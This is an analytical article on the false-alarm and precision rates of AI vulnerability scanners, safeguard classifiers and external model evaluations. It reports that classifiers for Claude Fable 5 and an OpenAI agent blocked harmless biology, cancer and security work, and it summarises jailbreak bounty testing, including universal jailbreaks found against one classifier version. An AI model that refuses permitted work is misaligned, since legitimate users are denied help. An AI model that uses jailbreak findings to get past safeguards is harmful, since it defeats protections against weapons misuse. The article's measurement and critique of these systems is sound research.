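Stenberg did not run the model or choose the prompts, and he did not know what the scan cost. According to the report he received, the model had checked every candidate finding against the source code before recording it, so he was judging a list the model had already filtered.

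The scan covered about 178,000 lines of code and reported five security vulnerabilities that the model labelled "confirmed". After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives, because curl's documentation already describes the behaviour the model flagged. The team considered the last one an ordinary bug.

Precision was therefore 20%, or 40% if the ordinary bug counts as a correct finding. One correct finding in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. In all, the model described about twenty bugs, most of which it did not call vulnerabilities, and Stenberg saw barely any false positives among them. It seems to have been better at finding bugs than at judging whether they mattered for security.

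Even a much longer list from curl would not give a general rate. Developers have tested and audited curl for years, and AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the eight to ten months before the scan. Few flaws were left to find, and when flaws are rare, precision falls even if the detector is no worse. Firefox had many more flaws to find, and Mozilla credited the model with finding 271 vulnerabilities in one version.

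The scan also seems to have missed a good deal. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, counted eighteen vulnerabilities awaiting announcement. If even a few of those the scan didn't report were in the code scanned in May, the model missed more than it found. An engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, had just reported 22 issues from a week-long review, and curl treated one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

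Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, because he saw no sign that it was much better than the AI tools he already used. But he thinks those tools find security flaws far better than any traditional code analyser, partly because they can notice when code doesn't match its comments or a protocol's specification. He expects projects that have never used such tools to find a great many flaws when they start.

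*High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written before the scan, reported that curl was no longer receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written submissions. About 15–16% of incoming security reports were real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. The scan's rate of one in five is close to that.

### Palo Alto Networks and the 30% figure

Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, ran AI models over the code of more than 130 of its own products. In its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), the company announced 26 CVEs (public identifiers for disclosed vulnerabilities) covering 75 issues. It usually publishes fewer than five CVEs a month.

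Axios reported in *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* that the company saw a false-positive rate of about 30% across its products. The company had been working with Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Axios did not give a separate rate for each model.

The 30% figure makes sense as the share of reported findings that were wrong, which means a precision of about 70%. It is almost certainly not a false-positive rate in the strict sense. If the models had wrongly flagged 30% of all sound functions, a product with 100,000 functions would have produced about 30,000 false alarms. If the 30% applied to the findings behind the 75 issues, the engineers would have read about 107 reports and rejected 32, which is a manageable amount of work and a far better result than curl's.

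The rate fell as the company "trained" the models on the environment they were searching. An earlier story, Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026), reports that it varied widely with this training and with the background information supplied. The training may have consisted largely of better instructions and documents, since the company writes of learning how to give the models "the right context". Such context would help because a function that doesn't check its input looks dangerous to a reader who doesn't know that another component has already checked it. Three of curl's five findings failed for a similar reason.

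Axios gave neither the counts behind the 30% nor the rate after the improvement, and the company assessed its own results. Cisco, which also sells security products, was harsher, describing frontier models' vulnerability claims as "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless" in a specification that Axios quotes. Cisco got better results by requiring claims in a checkable form and then having the system check them.

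### AISLE's isolated function

AISLE sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. In April 2026 its founder, Stanislav Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of the analysis that Anthropic had presented as the work of an exceptional model.

His main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. The faulty function rebuilds the header of a network message in a 128-byte area of memory. After the first 32 bytes are filled, it copies in a credential from the other computer without checking whether the credential fits in the remaining 96. An attacker can send a longer credential, overwrite the neighbouring memory and take control of the machine.

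Fort gave the models only this function, so they did not have to find it among FreeBSD's millions of lines of code. He also told them that it handles credentials from the network and that the length comes from the incoming packet. Each model got one question and no tools. All eight found the overflow, including a model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments).

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. The prompt included a hint about the cause, a suggestion to consider "wraparound", in which a number passes the top of its range and starts again at the bottom. Only one of the eight models worked out the whole flaw.

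After publication, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the FreeBSD function as it stood after the developers had added the missing length check. The model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions and published the results on 9 April.

| Model | Flagged the vulnerable version | Flagged the corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
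| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All six | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Fort's appendix adds one run of a seventh model, Gemma 4 31B, on the corrected code. That run also produced a false alarm, bringing the total to 13 in 19 runs.

The models most often argued that an attacker could send a negative length, which would be below the limit and so pass the new check. This is wrong because FreeBSD stores the length as an unsigned integer, which cannot be negative. Even if the length could be negative, C would convert it to a huge positive number before the comparison, and the check would reject it.

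### Why corrected code is a good test

A program that printed "vulnerable" for every input would also score 18 out of 18 on the vulnerable version. Testing on the corrected version distinguishes such a program from a real detector. The two versions are nearly identical, with the same subject, programming style and risky-looking copy into a small area of memory. A model that flags both is probably reacting to those features, because the corrected version no longer has the one flaw that made the code unsafe.

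Corrected code also lets a tester recognize false alarms about a known flaw, because the developers have identified that flaw and removed it. For most code, nobody knows whether a function is sound, so a tester can't tell a false alarm from a discovery. An alarm about something else in the corrected function may still be right, so *Beyond True or False* (2026) doesn't count such alarms as false. Even so, fewer than 30% of responses in its test of ten models reasoned correctly about both the flawed and corrected versions of the same code.

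A detector with Fort's pooled rates would be almost useless on an ordinary codebase. If one function in 1,000 has a flaw, the detector would flag that function and two thirds of the 999 sound ones, or 666. An engineer would then have 667 alarms to read for one real flaw. Checking functions at random would take only one and a half times as long on average.

The real number would probably be lower, because the corrected function is an unusually hard case. It still copies untrusted data into a fixed-size buffer, which looks more suspicious than what most functions do. The 18 runs also cover only this function, so they provide little evidence about other code. The models differed widely, which the average doesn't show. GPT-OSS-120b raised no false alarms in its three runs, although that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 63%.

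### The isolation objection

Most critics of Fort's test objected that the models were given an isolated function, when the hardest part of the search is picking out the right few dozen lines. Fort acknowledged this in his original post and called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve alone. But he argued that a well-designed system would narrow down the code in the same way before giving it to the model.

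*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, measured how much the isolation helped. It tested five models, giving each one the whole file in eight runs and the single function in another eight. Given only the FreeBSD function, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the bug in all 24 runs. Given the whole file, they named the right function as their main finding in two of 24. On the OpenBSD file, the five models did so in only one of 40 runs.

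David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, also gave models the whole file, along with tools for reading and searching it. They tested six flaws that Anthropic had publicised or they could link to Mythos with high confidence. GPT-5.5 found the target flaw in 5 of 18 attempts and Kimi K2 in none. A model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 found it once, though the identifier printed in the paper belongs to the older Claude Opus 4. The three models submitted 53 candidate findings, most of them plausible problems other than the target. Four of the six successes were on the FreeBSD flaw, Fort's main example, which suggests it was probably the easiest of the set.

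Some evidence points the other way. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reproduced the FreeBSD flaw for under $30 per file scanned. Only Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw.

### AISLE's second attempt

Fort answered the objection on 14 April with a scanner called nano-analyzer, which he described in *System Over Model*. It handles each file separately, in three stages. A cheap model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. In a second request, the model uses the briefing to look for bugs. In the last stage, the model reviews each finding several times, using a tool to search the rest of the code, and the scanner uses a final request to decide whether to keep it.

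Fort ran six models three times each on the complete FreeBSD file, which has 1,653 lines. They wrongly reported the flaw in the corrected version in only 1 of 18 runs, but they also found the real flaw in only 13 of 18. The set of models had changed, so the totals are not directly comparable with the first test. Three models took part in both:

| GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B | Real flaw found | Corrected version flagged |
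|---|---|---|
| Isolated function, one question | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Whole file, nano-analyzer | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

That is an improvement on a harder task. GPT-OSS-20b flagged the corrected function every time in the first test and never in the second. But Fort appears to have scored the corrected file only for findings related to the known flaw, so a false alarm about any of the file's other functions would not have counted.

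Those other alarms matter most in a real search. When Fort ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, hundreds of findings passed the review stage. He sorted them by confidence and looked closely at the top 30 to 40. The maintainers confirmed that some of these were real bugs. Fort did not publish how many of the 30 to 40 were false, and nobody reviewed the rest.

*System Over Model, Tested*, by a researcher who sells training in this kind of work, fills part of the gap. The researcher ran AISLE's scanner with Gemma 4 31B on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the famous flaw. The scanner proposed 157 candidates and approved 30. The researcher read all 30 and found one real defect (a precision of 3%), which was not the famous flaw.

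The missed flaw was partly bad luck, because the same model found it in all 17 repeat scans of that file. The false alarms were a more lasting problem. The author added a stage that required the model to trace each finding to a point an attacker could reach. This cut the list from 30 findings to 5, and when the author entered the famous flaw separately, the filter kept it all five times. AISLE's argument that the surrounding system matters as much as the model holds up fairly well here, but AISLE's system still needed the extra stage to produce a list worth reading.

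AISLE had an obvious interest in the outcome, because its business depends on customers believing they don't need a restricted model from Anthropic. AISLE also presented the curl scan as confirmation of its argument, on a page advertising that curl uses its product. The comparison favors AISLE, because its tool had been removing flaws from curl for months before Mythos scanned the code. Fort has since pointed to six more curl CVEs that AISLE found and Mythos missed. The Canadian AI company Cohere acquired AISLE in November 2026.

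To its credit, AISLE published the unfavourable result within two days and released its transcripts. It has been less forthcoming about false alarms since then. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva et al., 2026), written entirely by people at or affiliated with AISLE, tested ten inexpensive models on 95 flaws that the company had discovered. The best model found 65. Every task contained a known flaw, so the test measures recall and, as the paper states, cannot give precision or a false-positive rate. As a rough substitute, the paper reports that the models produced three to four separate findings for every known flaw they rediscovered, but nobody checked whether the extra findings were real.

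### Benchmarks that count false alarms

In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) found false-positive rates between 10% and 50% when six frontier models judged individual functions. In the codebase with one flaw per 1,000 functions, these rates would produce roughly 100 to 500 false alarms per 1,000 functions. They favour specialised models. The best of these had a false-positive rate of 9.7% and a precision of 90% on a test set with many flaws, but its precision could not exceed about 1% with one flaw per 1,000 functions.

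*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), mostly by researchers at Cisco, tests models on whole projects. It has 500 real vulnerabilities, each with a copy of the project from just before the fix and another from just after. The model gets only the general type of weakness and 15 commands for exploring the project. It should name the files that the fix changed when given the earlier copy, and report nothing when given the later one.

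| System | Score for finding the files (1 is perfect) | Corrected projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 0.229 | 72% |
| Antares-3B, a specialised model | 0.223 | 97% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 42% |
| Semgrep, a rule-based tool | 0.086 | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.069 | 28% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.024 | 13% |
| Granite-4.0-1B | 0.000 | 0% |

The models that found the most vulnerabilities also raised many false alarms. A low rate in the last column may partly reflect timeouts or missing answers, which count as correct on the corrected copy. Granite raised no false alarms but also found no vulnerabilities. GPT-OSS-120B, which never flagged Fort's corrected function, flagged more than a quarter of these projects.

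Some of the alarms may be correct, since a large project can contain a second flaw of the same type. Telling the model which weakness to look for can also lead it to report one. The benchmark includes no Claude model and nothing from OpenAI newer than GPT-5.5, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

Developers can reduce false alarms, but they usually miss more real vulnerabilities as a result. *MetaVul* (2026) describes an automated search for better instructions and tools to use with a model. As the search went on, precision generally rose and recall fell, as also happened between Fort's two tests.

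Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) gives an outside estimate of Mythos's precision and recall. It covers one kind of flaw, in which a web application lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 such flaws in four codebases. Mythos found 20 of them, a recall of 13.9%, with a precision of 80%. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2% of the flaws, with a slightly lower precision of 76.5%.

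The precision is below the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, possibly because this type of flaw, which lets a user open someone else's record, causes no crash that would confirm the finding. Semgrep also scored Mythos differently from the other models and could run it only inside Anthropic's scanning product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once. That setup could account for much of the low recall. When Semgrep ran another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in three setups, the highest recall was 6.5 times the lowest.

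## Safeguard classifiers: safety claims that report false alarms

The companies that announced AI-found vulnerabilities mostly reported successes, and outsiders had to search for the false alarms. Developers have been more open about the errors of safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers and block those classified as harmful. A false alarm denies an answer to a paying customer who asked something harmless, so developers have a commercial reason to keep the false alarm rate low and to publish it.

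### How a classifier decides

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its classifiers. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what users may ask for (such as an explanation of high-school chemistry) and what they may not (such as help with purifying restricted chemicals). A language model writes example requests and answers based on the rules, and the researchers translate and reword them to add variety. They then train two classifiers on the examples. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the main model produces it and can cut it off partway.

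Each classifier produces a score between 0 and 1, roughly the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system blocks any exchange that scores above it. The table uses invented figures for one classifier that screens 100 harmful and 100,000 harmless requests.

| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (blocks everything) | 100 of 100 | 100,000 of 100,000 |
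| 0.2 | 99 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 5 |
| 1 (blocks nothing) | 0 | 0 |

The developer could truthfully advertise that the classifier stops 99% of harmful requests with the threshold at 0.2, or that it raises one false alarm per 20,000 harmless requests with the threshold at 0.95. To judge the classifier, a reader needs both rates, measured at the same threshold on the same version.

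*BioFirewall* (2026) reports how three Claude models responded to toxin sequences and harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected to only one sequence, a harmless one with invalid characters, so its false-positive rate was almost zero, but it caught no toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences. Sonnet 5 had the best detection rate of the three, but most biologists would rather use Opus 4.8. Some of these refusals may have come from the models themselves rather than a separate classifier.

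### Three systems in the 2025 paper

Sharma and colleagues tested several versions of their classifiers, and the paper's best-known figures come from different versions. The first two versions in the table covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the last covered only chemical weapons.

| Version | Test on harmful requests | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 4,700 hours of attacks by bounty participants | About 44% |
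| Improved | Replay of a sample of the participants' requests | About 1.74% |
| Improved, chemical weapons only | 5,681 automated attempts, about 95% stopped | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

The paper's abstract mentions the 0.38% and more than 3,000 hours of human testing, but not the 44%. The system that withstood that testing was refusing nearly half of ordinary traffic, which makes attackers much easier to stop. A hurried reader of the abstract could conclude that this system had hardly any false alarms. The main text does report the 44%, and the abstract calls the attacked version "early".

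For the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne and estimates that 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. The participants submitted 113 reports. No participant obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives, although some extracted harmful information.

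The 95% comes from software-generated attempts on the chemical-weapons version. Without the classifiers, the model stopped only 14% of them. All 5,681 attempts pursued the same ten questions, which limits their variety. This version also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The 0.38% comes from 5,000 randomly chosen conversations on Claude.ai, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. A sample of that size gives a margin of error from roughly 0.2% to 0.55%, which is precise enough. A bigger problem is that the average covers all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with chemistry. If 2% of conversations concerned chemistry and all the extra refusals fell on those, the classifiers would be refusing an extra 19% of them. Sharma and colleagues report that the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

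### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer design, in which classifiers judge each answer together with the request that led to it. To save computing power, the system works in two stages. A probe, which is a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity, screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because the larger classifier corrects most of them before a user notices.

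The researchers compared this system with a rebuilt version of its predecessor and two intermediate designs. A "serious failure" in the table is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing overhead (predecessor = 100) | Serious failures found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt predecessor | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
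| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in computation, which fell by more than 96%. False alarms fell by about a third compared with the rebuilt predecessor, and both intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% rate with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, which suggests a nearly eightfold reduction, but the 0.38% came from a different classifier with different rules.

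The researchers set the thresholds of the earlier systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Fixing one error rate and comparing the other is a sound way to rank classifiers, but it means that a low refusal rate is partly a setting, which the developer can change at any time.

The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. If the final system failed as often as its predecessor, testers would expect between three and four serious failures in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

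The bounty participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. After considerable effort, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe. The British government's AISI, the American government's CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested various versions. Anthropic has written that government testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, and that it used their findings to strengthen the classifiers.

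None of this testing measures recall on harmful requests from real users, which would require checking conversations the classifiers passed. The 0.05% figure is more useful because it comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, which the classifiers scored in the background. It counts every conversation they would have blocked, rightly or wrongly, so the share they would have blocked wrongly cannot be higher. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations would have at most 5,000 false alarms.

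### Zero false positives in the nuclear test

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, had built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs during a year of testing Claude. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on synthetic conversations written by a model. It could not use real conversations because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy.

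Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful conversations, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all conversations correctly. The company said this suggested that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions". That claim is stronger than the test supports, because a small test can easily produce no false alarms by chance.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless conversations. The probability that it makes no mistake in *n* independent harmless conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

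(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 harmless conversations without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Anthropic did not publish the number of harmless conversations in the test, but its percentages allow an estimate. All the errors were missed harmful conversations. These misses were 3.8% of the whole test and 5.2% of the harmful conversations, so about 73% of the test (3.8 / 5.2) was harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 synthetic prompts. If the percentages come from about 300 prompts, around 81 were harmless, and the upper bound on the false alarm rate is 3/81, or 3.7%.

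If a service has ten million conversations a month and one in a thousand is a harmless discussion of nuclear topics, a 3.7% rate on those discussions would produce 370 false flags a month. The same rate across all ten million conversations would produce 370,000. The real number is probably far lower, since a classifier is unlikely to mistake a recipe for a weapons question, but the test cannot show that. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, Anthropic would need to test three million harmless conversations without a false alarm.

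Even the 3.7% figure holds only if the test conversations were independent of one another and resembled real ones. Synthetic conversations tend to meet neither condition. A model that writes 81 harmless prompts from the same instructions may produce many near-copies, and Anthropic acknowledged that its examples were clearer than what users write.

The classifier soon raised false alarms on real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these flags with a later step that summarises several flagged conversations together, which supplies the missing context. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers. This was a fair test of detection because they did not know it was running and had not adapted their requests to it. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the mistakes,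 but it gave no count of false flags, correct flags or conversations screened, so readers had less evidence of the classifier's accuracy after deployment than from the synthetic test.

### Claude Fable 5 and the people it blocked

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers to detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic said at launch that it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious and that they would sometimes block harmless requests. The blogger thezvi estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that they fired on about 5% of ordinary queries. That is a hundred times the rate in Cunningham and colleagues' trial, though the new classifiers covered more subjects.

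Users complained within a day. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said that Fable refused anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, even a request to read a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*). Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that basic questions about cancer made Claude switch to a less capable model. Anthropic told the outlet that it had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative". OpenAI has had similar complaints. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user says they left the company's coding agent to work on a research task overnight, but a biology safeguard stopped it.

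Complaints are evidence that false alarms happen, but they don't measure how often. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by an unnamed tester, measured the rate on 120 questions from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the questions, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
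| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The overall rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects, because the rate was 0% for mathematics and 100% for high-school biology. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The samples are small, but 15 blocks out of 15 in high-school biology would be very unlikely if the true rate for such questions were below about 80%.

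Anthropic later confirmed that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. The company had since rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. It gave no matching figure for harmful requests, saying only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on them. Raising the threshold could also cut blocks by 85%, but the classifier would then miss more attacks. Retraining may well have avoided this, but readers can't tell without the detection rates before and after.

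A cybersecurity figure from July has the opposite gap. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the technique that had prompted US export controls on the model "in over 99% of cases". That is a detection rate for a single technique. Anthropic explained separately that it had given Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so that a request had to look very clearly safe to get through, and that it accepted more false positives as a result.

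The margin also makes it harder to say what a false positive is. Anthropic still deliberately blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design, because the same knowledge can help someone make a weapon. If a scientist's harmless request about a vaccine project triggers the classifier, that is a false alarm in the ordinary sense. But Anthropic's September system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", and by that definition the classifier worked correctly. A developer could therefore lower its false-positive rate by widening what it intends to block.

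### Both rates in a system card

That document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, comes closer to what a reader needs than the earlier announcements do. It charts both the cybersecurity classifiers' recall on harmful requests and the share of defensive work they block. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale on the harmful set. They blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's did, but more than those of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's lower rate came with a trade-off, as its safeguards missed some harmful searches for flaws in compiled programs.

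The harmless cases came from real traffic, which avoids the main weakness of the nuclear test. But a language model labeled which sessions were purely defensive. If it makes the same mistakes as the classifier, it will label a wrongly blocked session as harmful, and the false alarm won't be counted. Having people check a few hundred of its labels would show how often this happens.

In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also claims a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that the newer model handles unsafe requests better and refuses fewer harmless ones. Moving a threshold cannot achieve both, so the claim is meaningful if the two rates support it.

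### What an outsider could reproduce

Anyone with access to a model can repeat the exam-question test, because the questions are public and the tester documented the script. Repeating it is useful because a developer can adjust a classifier on its servers without changing the model's name, so the results describe the classifier only at the time of the test. In June the safeguards blocked 32 of the 45 questions in high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine. If the 85% reduction had applied evenly to such questions, a second run after the August update would have found about five blocked.

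An outsider could also send a sample of WildChat to a public model and count how many conversations are blocked. If the classifier blocked 0.1% of them, 10,000 conversations would produce only about ten blocks, so the estimate would be rough. The outsider would also have to distinguish the classifier's blocks from the main model's refusals.

Outsiders cannot check the refusal rates on real traffic, because these depend on private conversations. They cannot check the nuclear result either, because Anthropic published neither the prompts nor the list of warning signs. The NNSA did check that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, but it had helped to build the system. Detection rates in general are hard to reproduce, because the tests use harmful requests that a developer has good reason to keep private. For cybersecurity, Anthropic runs a HackerOne programme where researchers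 can submit jailbreaks, but this produces individual failures rather than a rate.

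## How much of a model evaluators can see, and what it does to their error rates

Anyone with an account can send exam questions to Claude Fable 5 and count the refusals. An evaluator who works with the developer can often do more, because the developer can switch off the safeguards, show the model's reasoning or give access to its internal calculations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a January 2026 proposal by Charnock and colleagues, sorts these kinds of access into levels and argues that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability or overestimate one.

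### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A language model passes text through many layers of calculation, and the last step gives every possible next word a probability. Activations are the numbers that the layers produce along the way, and weights are the fixed numbers that the model learned in training. The three levels of access differ in how much of this evaluators can see or change.

| Level | What evaluators can do | Errors it can reduce | Security cost |
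|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send questions and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and sometimes on versions without safeguards | Misses caused by refusals and filters | Someone could misuse a version without safeguards |
| Grey-box | Also see word probabilities and some activations, and train the model further on their own data | Misses caused by weak prompting; errors in either direction caused by small samples | Probabilities can reveal the model's design |
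| White-box | See and change all activations, choose the training objective, and inspect the safeguard classifiers directly | Misses that no prompt would expose | Evaluators could reconstruct parts of the model |

Even black-box access can be much better than an ordinary account. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, an ordinary user can't tell whether it is able to. Evaluators can usually find out with a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. But they can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on how good they are at prompting.

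Grey-box access makes measurements more precise. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70% of the time. An evaluator who asks ten times will typically get a figure about 14 percentage points too high or too low. With grey-box access, the evaluator can see the model's probabilities and read the 70% from a single query.

Grey-box evaluators can also train the model on their own examples, which often brings out abilities that prompting misses. This risks false positives, because training the model on too much material about the subject may teach it a skill that evaluators then report as one it already had.

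White-box access lets evaluators search for dangerous behaviour by changing a model's activations as well as its prompts. Charnock and colleagues expect this level of access to give the most accurate results. Their evidence comes from open-weight models, because they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They give no error rates for the different levels of access.

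### Time, computing power and background information

Evaluators who have three weeks or less rarely have time to design new tests or repeat those that failed. More time reduces false negatives because evaluators can try harder to bring out an ability, and it reduces false positives because they can check a surprising result before reporting it. A longer evaluation also takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The developer may change the model in the meantime, so that the version tested is not the one released.

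Computing power limits what evaluators can detect in much the same way that access does, although Charnock and colleagues don't treat it as a separate kind of access. If a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of 1,000, evaluators who run 500 attempts have a 39% chance of seeing it. With 5,000 attempts, the chance is over 99%. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its assessments, but that companies have provided access and tokens. If a developer supplies few tokens, evaluators are more likely to miss dangerous behaviour.

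The third kind of access is information about the model: its training data, deployment and safeguards, and the developer's own test results. Charnock and colleagues describe three degrees of disclosure for each. For internal tests, the lowest is a set of yes-or-no statements, the next adds the methods and sample sizes, and the highest includes full reports and transcripts.

They then combine model access, information and time into three packages. AL1 gives black-box access for at least 20 business days, AL2 adds grey-box access and more information, and AL3 adds white-box access, comprehensive information and still more time. Even AL1 includes performance figures for the safeguards. Anthropic did not publish the detection rates of Claude Fable 5's biology classifier from before and after its August update, but an evaluator with AL1 access to the model could have asked for them.

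Information from a developer helps an evaluator only if it is true, and an evaluator with only black-box access can do little to check it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" raised METR's confidence that its GPT-5 results were not misleading. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR again based its assessment partly on statements from OpenAI about training and expected capabilities.

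### What evaluators have received before release

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has compared the outside testing of several models from 2025. Much of its information comes from the companies' own survey answers. The table combines this comparison with the one-week figure that Charnock and colleagues give for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | Longest outside access before release | What evaluators received |
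|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About one week | An early version |
| GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Early versions and the final launch candidates, with filters off and in a helpful-only or base form |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | A preview version with filters off |
| Grok 4 | More than five weeks | A helpful-only or base version |

All of this is black-box access. The comparison lists no outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

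The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as enough for most evaluations. According to the table, evaluators had less time than this with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but METR reported receiving GPT-5 four weeks before its release. OpenAI's shorter figure is for continuous access, which may explain the difference. Charnock and colleagues wrote that no leading company appeared to have allowed more than 20 business days, but xAI's answer about Grok 4 contradicts this. xAI did not name its evaluators, so outsiders can't check its answer with them.

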